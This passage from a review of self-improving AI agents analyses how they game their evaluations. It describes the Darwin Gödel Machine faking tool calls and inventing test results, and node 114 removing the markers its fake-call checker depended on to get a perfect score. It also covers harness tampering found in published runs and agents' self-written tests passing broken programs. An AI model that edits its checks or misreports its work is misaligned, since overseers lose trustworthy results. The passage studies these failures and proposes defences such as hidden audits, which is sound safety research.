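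The paper's own method, EvalAlloc, tests the first ten scaffolds on all 300 tasks and each later one on 60. Of those 60, 54 are the same for every later scaffold, chosen because the first ten had mixed results on them. After the search, EvalAlloc tests the surviving scaffolds on more and more tasks while cutting their number from 30 to 15, then 8, then 1. Without this final stage, the ShinkaEvolve score fell by 1.7 points.

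Testing every scaffold on the same tasks makes comparisons more reliable. In replays of finished searches, EvalAlloc's scoring method correctly ordered 73% of pairs of closely matched scaffolds when both were tested on the same tasks, and 67% when each was tested on its own tasks from a similar pool.

The last three policies in the table differ by only one or two points, with three runs per benchmark, so the safest conclusion is that doing about half the evaluation works roughly as well as doing all of it. The later stages used more tasks of the same kind, so a scaffold that exploited the scoring would pass every stage.

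Ren and colleagues ran no tasks during the search. Their system, ELITE, reads its own code, proposes several improvements and implements each in a separate copy of the same parent. It then compares the copies, works out which changes are compatible, and writes one successor that combines them. The successor only has to pass fixed checks, such as whether it compiles and can call its tools. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, the score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The DGM reached 86.7% and the HGM 88.3%, but they took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long.

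ELITE has no access to task scores, so it can't overfit to them or game them, but it also can't detect when a successor is worse than its parent. ELITE succeeded, whereas unevaluated search did poorly in Luo and colleagues' experiments, where it returned the last scaffold that ran. Careful comparison of the code may explain the difference, but the models and tasks also differed.

### Paying for measured work

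Economists studied narrow measurement long before AI agents existed. In the standard model of employment, a worker has one task and works harder when results pay more. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) lets the worker divide effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The paper's main example is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

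Suppose there is one measured task and one unmeasured task, and the worker is indifferent to risk. If the worker does some of each, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The fraction, which comes from the worker's costs, is how much effort the unmeasured task loses for each extra unit on the measured one. The bonus should be smaller than $B_1$ if the tasks compete for time, and larger if work on one makes the other easier.

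Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building job that is worthless if done without care, where the contractor's speed can be measured but not the care taken. Any bonus for speed draws all effort away from care, so a fixed wage is better, provided the contractor will do some work without a bonus. They also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different workers.

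For Mender, the equivalent of a smaller bonus would be weaker selection. The DGM already selects weakly when it picks parents, since a version that scores 100% gets only 4% more weight than one that scores 80% and has as many children. But selection is at full strength at the end, when its designers choose the single highest scorer. To divide the work, designers could let the loop rewrite Mender's editing tools, which tests measure fairly well, and have people maintain its rules for refusing harmful requests.

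### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026) apply this theory to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of work has $N$ dimensions, with $N$ at least 2.
2. The evaluator covers only $K$ of them, with $K$ smaller than $N$.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluator.
4. The agent's total effort is limited.
5. Tools interact, so the number of quality dimensions grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools.

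Let $w_i$ be how much the designers value quality $i$, and $r_i$ how strongly the evaluator rewards it. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluator covers quality } i\\(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluator drives the agent's behaviour. More effort on a quality always helps, but with diminishing returns. The main result uses only the first four axioms. If the agent puts some effort into every quality, each one that the evaluator misses gets less than the designers would want, and the work as a whole is worth less than it could be.

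Their distortion index, $D_i=\tilde w_i/w_i$, is meant to predict which qualities will get too much or too little effort. Suppose Mender's designers value three qualities equally, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and quality grows with the square root of effort.

| Quality | Reward weight | Distortion index | Effort designers want | Effort the agent gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bug is gone | 2.0 | 1.5 | 33.3% | 60.6% |
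| The program runs fast | 1.2 | 1.1 | 33.3% | 32.6% |
| The code is easy to maintain | None | 0.5 | 33.3% | 6.7% |

Wang and Huang state that a quality with an index above 1 gets too much effort. But in this example, speed has an index of 1.1 and gets slightly too little, because bug fixing takes so much. Ranking qualities by the index also works only when the designers value them equally. We can safely predict only that the qualities with no reward will get too little effort.

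From their fifth axiom, Wang and Huang prove that as an agent gains tools, test coverage approaches zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs of tools. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality to check, ten tools bring 55 qualities and 40 tools bring 820. With five tests per tool, each covering one quality, coverage falls from 91% to 24%. Testing a whole job may reduce this problem, since the test can fail if any one interaction breaks. They reply that a single score compresses all the qualities into one number, which is true, but that number can still fall when any of them gets worse.

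They also claim that gaming then grows without bound, which does not follow from the model. If the evaluator covered nothing, every weight would shrink by the same factor, and the agent would divide its effort exactly as the designers want, as it does under the fixed wage. If the evaluator gives a reward weight of 2.0 to every quality it covers, and the other assumptions stay the same, the loss of value is 2% with ten tools, 13% with 40, and 2% again with 1,000, when coverage is only 1%. The loss is greatest when the evaluator covers some of what matters and rewards it strongly.

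Wang and Huang also make two conjectures, which they say are unproved. The first is that above some level of capability, an agent will spend part of its effort making its work harder to judge, without touching the evaluator's code. The second is that greater capability could then make the results worse for its designers. The argument assumes that evaluators cover less as agents become more capable, because more complex work is harder to assess. That is plausible, but better evaluators or simpler output could offset it.

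### Evaluators with too few tasks

An evaluator can't test for needs it doesn't know about. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2026) studies a theoretical setting in which an evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. An AI developer may know others, and it trains its model to get the best score.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the company has no reason to prepare for anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such set, there are cases in which the resulting model is worse for society than it could have been. They propose drawing the test task at random from a private set. The company then prepares for whatever it believes might come up. If $\mu$ describes how much each task matters and $\tilde\pi$ the company's beliefs about the test, society's loss is at most

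$$4B \times \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi)$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task, and TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions are. The company may prepare for tasks the evaluator doesn't have if it thinks they might appear.

This advantage fades as the company sees more tests. If the evaluator reveals $k$ tasks per round from a universe of $|F|$ tasks, the bound on the loss after $t$ rounds is $4B\,kt/(kt+|F|)$, assuming the company's initial beliefs were right. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows the company's learning about the tests but makes scores noisier. The evaluator can also keep adding tasks from areas it has neglected. In simulations based on 400 exam questions, the loss peaked and then shrank when the evaluator added such tasks, rather than continuing to grow.

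Truong and colleagues derive the value of $k$ that best balances noise against leakage. For 400 tasks, a 10% correction per round and task scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, that value is about three tasks. A score based on three tasks has a standard error of nearly 30 points, which is far too large for choosing between versions of Mender.

### Selection without a choice of effort

A teacher decides how to spend the day, and a company decides what to train for. Mender's versions, by contrast, differ mostly because of edits to their code, and the loop keeps the high-scoring ones. Wang and Huang require only that an agent behave as if it were maximising something. Selection can produce such behaviour, but only from the variation among the candidates.

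Suppose scores and some unmeasured quality $Q$ are jointly normally distributed among the candidates, with correlation $\rho$. Choosing a version whose score is $z$ standard deviations above average changes $Q$ on average by

$$\Delta Q=\rho\, z\,\sigma_Q$$

The best of 80 scores is typically about 2.4 standard deviations above average. If an unmeasured quality has a correlation of −0.2 with the score, picking the top scorer lowers that quality by about half a standard deviation on average. A correlation of +0.2 raises it by the same amount, and no correlation leaves it unchanged. In practice, the DGM's search on SWE-bench also improved its scores on Polyglot, while AFlow's search on short Python functions made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

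When a measure has heavy-tailed errors, its relationship to the goal can change at extreme scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the correlation between the two can turn negative when the errors follow a power law, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which maximising the measure minimises the goal.

The assumption of limited effort also fits these agents only loosely. In the experiments with RRSI, unrestricted evolution more than doubled the tokens used per attempt. An evolved scaffold can therefore do more of the measured work without doing less of anything else, and what it neglects is then its running cost. Strict limits on time or tokens bring the agents closer to the economists' model.

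The theory fits better when a language model inside the loop makes choices. For example, the DGM's diagnosing model reads the private tests before it proposes a change, so it can target what they measure.

Truong and colleagues' remedy would have to work through such a model. Drawing Mender's tests at random from its 50 Python bugs would not make selection favour skill in C++, because no version would be tested on a C++ bug. A proposing model that predicted C++ bugs might still suggest more general improvements. But if those improvements did not raise the Python score, selection would not favour keeping them.

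## Agents that edit the code that measures them

A broader set of tests improves selection only if the loop receives the true results. An agent that can edit what the scoring code reads can change the reported results without touching the scoring code. In the best-documented case, a DGM version deleted its log markers during an experiment meant to stop the agent from faking its test runs.

### Fake tool calls

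When its context grew very long, the DGM's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one log, it reported that six Django tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, though it had not run any tests. It said this speed was expected because the tests only simulated a database program.

These inventions affected later steps because the model's next input includes the agent's logs. Sakana AI's web article *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes how the agent then treated the invented results as proof that its code had passed.

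Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 150 iterations to see whether it could modify itself to stop faking tool calls. They tested each version on only three SWE-bench tasks, reasoning that a version that faked calls on one task would probably do so on others. A version earned one point on a task if its log contained no fake calls, and a second if it also used real tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

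To detect faked tool calls, the scaffold put special markers in the log whenever a tool ran. When the model faked a call, it tended to copy the format of the real entries, including the markers. Only the scaffold was supposed to write markers, so a checking function searched the model's own text for them, and finding one meant that the model had faked a call.

The researchers hid the checking functions from the agent while it edited itself. They also told it not to change the markers.

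### Nodes 96 and 114

Each version in the archive has a node number. Node 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67, which corresponds to five of the six available points. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use so that faked tool calls were easier to detect. Later changes added several countermeasures, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the model's text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues regard node 96 as a partial but honest solution.

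Deleting the fake text also deletes the markers that the checker looks for. The change is a real improvement only if it also stops the model from reading and relying on the invented result. A scaffold that deleted fakes from the log but left them in the model's context could have earned the same score without fixing the problem.

Node 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. The second replaced the marked log entries with a structured record of the tool's name, input and result. The scaffold no longer wrote any markers, so the model had none to copy and the checker had none to find. The checker therefore detected no more fakes, although the underlying problem remained. The new record held the same information as the old entries, and a comment in the code described the change as a switch to a structured format, so on its own the edit looks like routine cleanup.

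Sakana AI describes this edit as sabotaging the detection function. The code doesn't show whether the model made the edit to raise its score or only to reorganise its logs, and the loop would have treated both cases the same way. If the researchers had picked the highest-scoring node, they would have chosen node 114 over node 96.

### Why hiding the checker was not enough

Zhang and colleagues report that agents gamed this score more often when they could read the checking functions. They give no rates, so it is unclear how much hiding the functions helped. Node 114 did not need to see the checking code, because the markers were in the agent's own program and the instruction to leave them alone was a strong hint that something depended on them.

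The checker stayed intact, but it relied on a convention that the agent could change. It assumed that a text without markers contained no fake calls, which is true only while the scaffold marks the real ones. A rule that gave no points for a log without genuine markers would have rejected node 114. It would still have missed a version that kept the markers in the log but removed them from what the model reads, since the model would again have had no markers to copy. A safer checker would use a list of executed commands from a program that the agent cannot edit.

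The DGM's other safeguards did not prevent the edit either. Its agents run in sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access, which protect the host computer. Node 114 stayed within those limits and changed a file it was allowed to change. The researchers found the edit because the archive stores every modification with its ancestry, so they could read the few lines that produced the perfect score.

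This kind of review happens only when someone has a reason to look. A perfect score after two edits is suspicious, but a rise from 1.33 to 1.67 by the same method might have passed as ordinary progress.

### What the DGM and DGM-Hyperagents can edit

In the DGM's main experiments, the score depends much less on the agent's logs. The benchmark applies the agent's patch and runs its own tests, so a missing log entry cannot turn a failed task into a pass. The diagnosing model still uses the logs to choose what the agent should change next, so an edit that makes them misleading could misdirect the search without raising any score.

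Zhang and colleagues are not fully consistent about which code the DGM may edit. Their descriptions of the method and its safeguards limit changes to the agent's own Python code, but their ethics statement also includes "evaluation harnesses" in the scope of self-improvement.

DGM-Hyperagents gives the agent more freedom. The first version of the agent is told in one line to modify any part of the codebase. *Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues, lists memory, logging and error handling among the parts it can change. The agent cannot change the evaluator, a restriction meant partly to prevent gaming.

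The released code enforces part of this boundary by undoing the agent's edits to the evaluation code. According to the HyperAgents documentation, a third-party guide to the code, the codebase given to the agent includes the folder with that evaluation code, and the agent can edit the folder. When the agent finishes, the loop restores the folder to its original state before saving the changes.

The restored scoring program then loads the new agent's code and runs it on the tasks. According to the guide, the editing and the scoring both happen in the same container. Restoring the folder brings back the original scoring program, but does not by itself stop the code that the agent wrote from interfering with that program while both are running. It also doesn't protect against the method of node 114, because logging remains editable. Any evaluator that relied on the agent's logs would have the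 same weakness.

One side experiment also let the newest agent decide which versions became parents. The initial rule chose parents at random, but in all five runs the agents soon replaced it with a standard formula that balances a preference for high-scoring versions against a preference for those with few descendants. The average score on test tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The agents' rules were sensible, but an agent that controls parent selection could also favour its own descendants, which a fixed rule prevents.

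Both papers treat some fixed boundary as necessary for now. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unmodifiable part of the system could evaluate the rest and halt it. *Hyperagents* notes that every real system has a fixed boundary somewhere, but lists the evaluation procedure among the parts that later systems might gradually learn to modify.

### Auditing the changes

Researchers can read a few suspicious changes by hand, but a single run can produce a hundred or more. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang and colleagues tested whether language models could review them instead, then used one of the models to examine published runs.

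They give each case of tampering two labels. The first is the affected code's role in the loop: execution, evaluation, selection, recording or propagation to later rounds. The second is the obligation that the edit violates. The seven obligations are shown here with invented examples from Mender.

| Obligation | What must hold | An edit to Mender that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Count a bug as fixed if the patched program starts |
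| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it stands for | Log a run that timed out as completed |
| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows its set procedure | Give failed tasks a second try before scoring |
| Authorisation and access | Actions stay within the permitted boundary | Open the folder of private tests |
| Protected artefacts and state | Protected files and settings keep their contents | Rewrite a safety test so that it always passes |
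| Provenance | Each item belongs to the version, run and source it names | File the parent's result under the child's name |
| Completeness | Everything required is present | Leave crashed runs out of the summary |

Some edits fit more than one row. Node 114's change clearly concerns recording, but it both altered protected markers and left required entries out of the log.

No verified labels existed for real changes, so Wang and colleagues made labelled examples by planting edits. They took recorded changes from the DGM, DGM-Hyperagents and AFlow, along with the files from before each change. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then added one to five pairs of edits to each change. The two edits in a pair were in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose, but only one violated an obligation. Without this pairing, an auditor might learn to recognise Sol's coding style instead of tampering.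 The researchers checked part of the set by hand.

The auditors had two tasks. In classification, they judged a piece of code that the researchers pointed out, and the test set had about 1,800 cases. In localisation, they had to find the tampering themselves within the whole change. The table shows results for eight of the auditors.

| Auditor | Correct when shown the edit | Planted tampering found | Planted harmless edits flagged | Cost of the localisation test |
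|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

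Random guessing would be right about half the time in the first column. The small Qwen model found most of the tampering only because it flagged nearly everything. A simple classifier based on the words in the code did little better than chance, which suggests that no particular words give tampering away. The best models did well when they were told where to look, but all of them missed at least 13% of the planted edits when they had to search.

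They were much worse at explaining what was wrong. In the localisation test, Luna found the tampering and named the correct role for 40% of the planted edits, and the correct obligation for 46%. Among the edits it found, it got the role right only about half the time.

Luna's detection rate for tampering was 12 percentage points lower than Sol's, but it cost about 3% as much, so an operator could afford to have Luna read every new version the loop produces.

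### Findings in published runs

Wang and colleagues used Luna to audit the released records of five systems, calling it once per iteration. The systems were the DGM, DGM-Hyperagents, AFlow, ADAS and ScientistOne. In ADAS, a fixed program writes new agents. ScientistOne is a research system whose agents edit their workspaces but not their own scaffold.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
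|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Ancestry not recorded |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

ADAS has the highest rate of tampering in this sense, although its agents do not modify themselves. Such tampering can therefore appear wherever a model writes code that runs, scores or records an agent's work, even without self-modification. AFlow mainly rearranges a sequence of model calls, so there is less code in which these faults can appear.

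To measure persistence, Wang and colleagues traced the best agent's ancestry and counted the findings its ancestors had introduced that were still active. Some findings in the DGM and DGM-Hyperagents appeared within the first ten iterations and remained in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. A child inherits its parent's code, and selection by score does not remove an edit that does not lower the score.

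The counts don't show that selection favours such edits. The DGM's final agents carried 3.5 findings, about what three average changes would add at 1.18 findings per iteration. For DGM-Hyperagents, five or six average changes would add as many findings as its final agents carried.

The type of finding also varied between systems. In DGM-Hyperagents, 59% of findings concerned evaluation, and half of all its findings were breaches of procedure. In the DGM, 30% concerned recording. Node 114's edit would fall under that role, but it is probably not among these findings because the audit left out side experiments. In ADAS and ScientistOne, execution was the most common role. These shares are rough because Luna often named the wrong role in the planted tests.

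The 59% figure should not include edits to the official evaluation folder, because DGM-Hyperagents restores that folder before it saves a change. Much of what Luna labelled as evaluation may be code that the agents wrote for their own use. In one run, for example, an agent that predicted whether conferences would accept research papers had begun to predict acceptance for 99% of them. A check it had written for lopsided answers exposed the problem, and the next versions were more balanced. A mistake in such a check could count as tampering with evaluation even though the official score never depends on it. An agent that relies on a faulty check can still make poor decisions.

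### How many findings are false alarms?

Luna's false-alarm rate of 6.3% is the share of planted harmless edits that it flagged, not the share of its findings that are wrong. A real change can contain many harmless edits. If Luna flagged ordinary edits at the same rate, a change with 19 harmless edits would produce 1.2 false alarms on average, as many as Luna's total for a typical DGM iteration. Matching the total would take 15 harmless edits for DGM-Hyperagents and only three for AFlow. Luna would then flag more tampering in systems that make larger changes, even if none of them had tampered with anything.

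That calculation probably overstates the problem. The planted harmless edits closely resembled tampering, so they were harder to recognize as harmless than a new prompt or a corrected spelling would be. But Luna missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so it may have missed real cases too. False alarms raise the count and missed cases lower it, and the size of each error on real code is uncertain. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but they report no error rate for real changes in their main text.

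Relying on Luna as the only auditor adds to the uncertainty. Opus 5 and Sol found more of the planted tampering and raised more false alarms, so they would probably have produced different totals. Luna comes from the same model family as Sol, which wrote the planted edits. If models in one family tend to write and recognize similar kinds of tampering, Luna may have done better on the planted edits than on changes written by Claude, the model that edited the DGM's agents.

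Running a second auditor from another company on the same changes would show how much the findings depend on Luna. Human reviewers could then focus on the cases where the two auditors disagree. Without that comparison, the 63% for the DGM is best read as the share of iterations that deserve a closer look.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the DGM themselves and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. They described the modifications as mainly aimed at better coding. Their conclusion is milder than the audit's but does not directly contradict it, because the two reviews covered different things. An agent can break an obligation, for example by filing a result under the wrong version, without doing anything malicious.

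### Findings and false gains

The audit's definition requires neither intent nor a higher score, so a finding does not show that a reported gain was false. If Mender drops crashed runs from a summary that nobody uses for selection, its record is incomplete but its score is unchanged. The same edit raises the score if the loop calculates it from that summary. A reviewer has to trace where the summary is used to tell these cases apart.

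There is good evidence that much of the gain in the DGM's main results was real. Tampering is unlikely to explain why the SWE-bench agent's score doubled on Polyglot, because it would also have had to work against a second set of scoring scripts. The agent's lineage also contains changes that plausibly explain better coding, such as the finer editing tools.

DGM-Hyperagents provides similar evidence from tasks hidden from both the agents and the selection process. In one experiment, agents wrote reward functions, the formulas used to score a simulated four-legged robot's behavior during training. The search used a walking task, while the final test required a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The median score on that test rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 from directly rewarding height. The evolved agents' rewards almost always made the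 robot jump, a behavior that a false log entry could not have produced.

In the paper-review task, accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for a published AI reviewer. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so the early improvement came partly from learning to format answers correctly. That part of the gain does not reflect better judgement, but it involved no tampering for the audit to flag.

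Real gains and tampering can exist in the same agent, as the DGM's final agents may show. The audit would not show how many points each edit added, even if every finding were correct, because it involves reading the changes without rerunning the agents. Reverting the flagged edits in a final agent and repeating the benchmark would measure their effect directly. An unchanged score would mean that the edits had at most damaged the records. A large drop would need a closer look, because some flagged edits may also contain useful code.

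## Agents that write their own tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers chose its tests and tried to keep the agent away from them. Other designers let the agent write and revise its own tests because people can't write them fast enough. In open-ended work, people don't know in advance what a good solution looks like, and each new ability needs a test to check that later edits don't break it. If Mender starts repairing spreadsheets, it needs spreadsheet tests that week, and it is cheapest to have Mender write them.

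In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) calls one version of this approach "heuristic learning". A coding agent improves a program made of readable rules and maintains the program's tests, replays and logs. When an edit solves one problem, the stored tests can show whether it has brought back an old one. Weng had OpenAI's Codex write a program to play the Atari game Breakout. An early version scored 387, and later ones reached the maximum of 864. Codex could see the real game score after each run, so its progress did not depend on its own tests alone.

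### The same mistake in the code and the test

Suppose a shop wants a discount on orders of "at most ten items", and Mender misreads this as "fewer than ten". It writes code that gives no discount on ten items, and a test that expects none. Mender has not cheated, but the test always passes because it contains the same mistake as the code.

In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) planted this misreading in a small language model. The model then wrote tasks, ran its own code to get the answer key, and trained on its solutions that matched the key. In the first round of one run, the key contained the misreading on all 431 tasks that could be checked. Training on such keys never raised the model's accuracy above 3% on questions where the two readings differ. When a copy of the model without the planted error supplied the keys, accuracy reached 23% to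 58% after three rounds. The experiment changed the model's weights, but the same limit applies to scaffolds, because running code can't show whether it does what the user wanted.

Mistakes that nobody planted also spread from code to tests. For *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs from five language models and had the models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning produced more tests but did not close the gap. The researchers chose faults that were hard to detect, so both rates would probably be higher for ordinary bugs.

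Formal proof has the same weakness if the agent also writes the statement to be proved. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) reports an experiment in which a proof checker accepted 99.1% of a model's programs, but only 1.9% were tied to an external specification.

Many agent-written tests check very little. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, found that agents' test files on SWE-bench Verified printed values more often than they checked conditions. Telling agents to write more or fewer test files changed the number of solved tasks by at most 13 out of 500, which was not statistically significant for any model. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-ran 30 performance fixes that coding agents had written and software projects had accepted. Nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse, and the tests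 that came with the fixes could not have revealed this.

### Ten rounds of Atari

These studies mostly look at tests written once. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao et al., 2026) examines what happens when an agent keeps rewriting both a program and its tests. Each run started with a weak game-playing program and a first set of tests. In each of ten rounds, a language model read the current code and test results, then submitted new versions of the program and the tests. The agent's self-score, from 0 to 1, was usually the share of the agent's own tests that the program passed.

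The researchers measured true performance separately, as the average score over 30 full games that the agent never saw. These games included changed conditions, such as "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the player's previous move. The table gives each model's final game scores and the range of its self-scores over the five games.

| Model | Self-scores | Breakout | Pong | Space Invaders | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man |
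|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | – | 1.7 | −20.7 | 148 | 68 | 307 |
| Human | – | 30.5 | 14.6 | 1,669 | 42,055 | 6,952 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.71 to 0.97 | 9.0 | −21.0 | 310 | 110 | 204 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.70 to 0.91 | 7.9 | −16.2 | 282 | 71 | 1,572 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.75 to 0.92 | 5.6 | −21.0 | 137 | 0 | 364 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.92 to 1.00 | 5.4 | −21.0 | 70 | 80 | 345 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.92 to 0.96 | 0.0 | −21.0 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
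| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.96 to 1.00 | 19.1 | −21.0 | 270 | 100 | 550 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 in every game | 7.4 | −21.0 | 272 | 0 | 879 |

All 35 pairs of model and game had a final self-score of at least 0.70, yet 15 of the programs played worse than random. Six of the 15 were Pong programs that lost every point, which is only 0.3 points worse than random play. The other nine are stronger evidence, since five of them scored zero. GPT-5.5 had perfect final self-scores in every game, even though its programs lost every point in Pong and scored zero in Seaquest.

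Self-scores are not forecasts of game points, and they can't be compared between models because each agent wrote different tests. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the best program had the lowest self-score, 0.81. Part of the gap may also come from the changed conditions, which the agents could not have anticipated. But a loop that relies on self-scores would have treated nearly all these programs as successes.

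Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can end up with a bad program. In a failure to discover, the agent never finds a useful strategy, but its program already passes almost all its tests, so it has little reason to keep looking. In a failure to retain, the agent finds a good strategy and later edits it away. One Breakout program by DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its test pass rate stayed near 100%.

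Guo and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to damage their own strategies and that stronger ones are more stable, but their figures give this limited support. In a later Breakout comparison of four models, GPT-5.5's final programs scored an average of 9.5 points below their peak, compared with 5.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### Stricter rules for self-written tests

On Breakout, two rules for protecting an agent's tests each led to lower average scores than no protection for four of the six models tested. One rule forbids the agent from weakening its tests. The other requires every new program to beat a trivial baseline, which rules out tests that any program would pass.

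Neither rule tests whether the new program is better than the current one under the conditions that matter. If Mender is only allowed to strengthen its tests, it can add 50 checks on dates it already handles and still break its spreadsheet repairs. A Breakout program that scores 3 beats a paddle that never moves, even if the previous version scored 17.

### SEAL

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy called SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop). The agent keeps writing tests and using them to find bugs, but a hidden check outside its control decides which versions to keep. In round $t$, the loop holds a current program $\pi_t$ with its tests $T_t$, and the agent submits a new pair, $\pi'_t$ and $T'_t$. The loop then takes these steps:

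1. It runs basic validity checks. If the new version fails them, the loop rejects it and keeps the current pair.
2. It runs the agent's new tests and records the self-score, which has no effect on the decision.
3. It runs both programs on the same hidden audit, a fixed set of games or tasks. The current program's average score is $b_t$ and the new one's is $c_t$.
4. It calculates a tolerance, or slack: $\delta_t=\max(\delta_{\min},\,\rho\,|b_t|)$.
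5. It accepts the new version if
$$c_t \ge b_t-\delta_t$$
6. If it accepts, the new program and tests replace the old ones. Otherwise, the old program and tests both stay.
7. It tells the agent only "accept" or "reject". The audit tasks, scores and slack stay hidden.

The loop allows slack because audit scores are noisy. Without it, the loop would reject about half of all new versions that are exactly as good as the current one. For example, if $\rho$ is 10%, $\delta_{\min}$ is 1 point and the current program scores 14, the slack is 1.4, so a new program needs at least 12.6. The fixed minimum matters when scores are close to zero, where 10% of the score would allow for almost no noise.

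Slack also lets small losses build up, because each version is compared only with the one before it. Ten 10% drops in a row would leave about 35% of the original score.

Step 6 restores the old tests too, because tests written alongside a rejected program may share its mistake. Step 7 gives only a yes-or-no answer, which makes it harder for the agent to tune its program to the audit, although each answer still reveals a little.

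### Results on Breakout and other games

The main comparison used six models and three runs per setting. "Rollback on self-tests" also restores the old program and tests after a rejection, but the decision is based on the agent's own tests. The number after each ± is half the difference between the best and worst runs.

| Model | No protection | Tests may only get stricter | Must beat trivial baseline | Rollback on self-tests | SEAL | SEAL, audit scores revealed |
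|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
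| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

Every model had a higher average with SEAL than without protection. The difference was clearest for Gemini-3-Flash, whose average rose from 7.9 to 30.0. Judging by the ranges, its worst run with SEAL scored at least 17 and its best run without protection at most 9. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest average, but its results varied so much that its worst run with SEAL must have scored below 18, which is lower than its average without protection.

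Revealing the audit scores to the agent lowered Doubao's average from 35.1 to 12.7 and GPT-5.5's from 15.2 to 8.3. The difference was small or zero for the other four models. Three runs with ranges this wide are too few to establish how much hiding the scores matters, but there is no sign that revealing them helps.

The number of programs each agent proposed varied across settings, so some of SEAL's lead could have come from extra attempts. Guo and colleagues therefore gave four models equal numbers of proposals in a smaller comparison.

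| Average over the same four models | No protection | Rollback on self-tests | SEAL |
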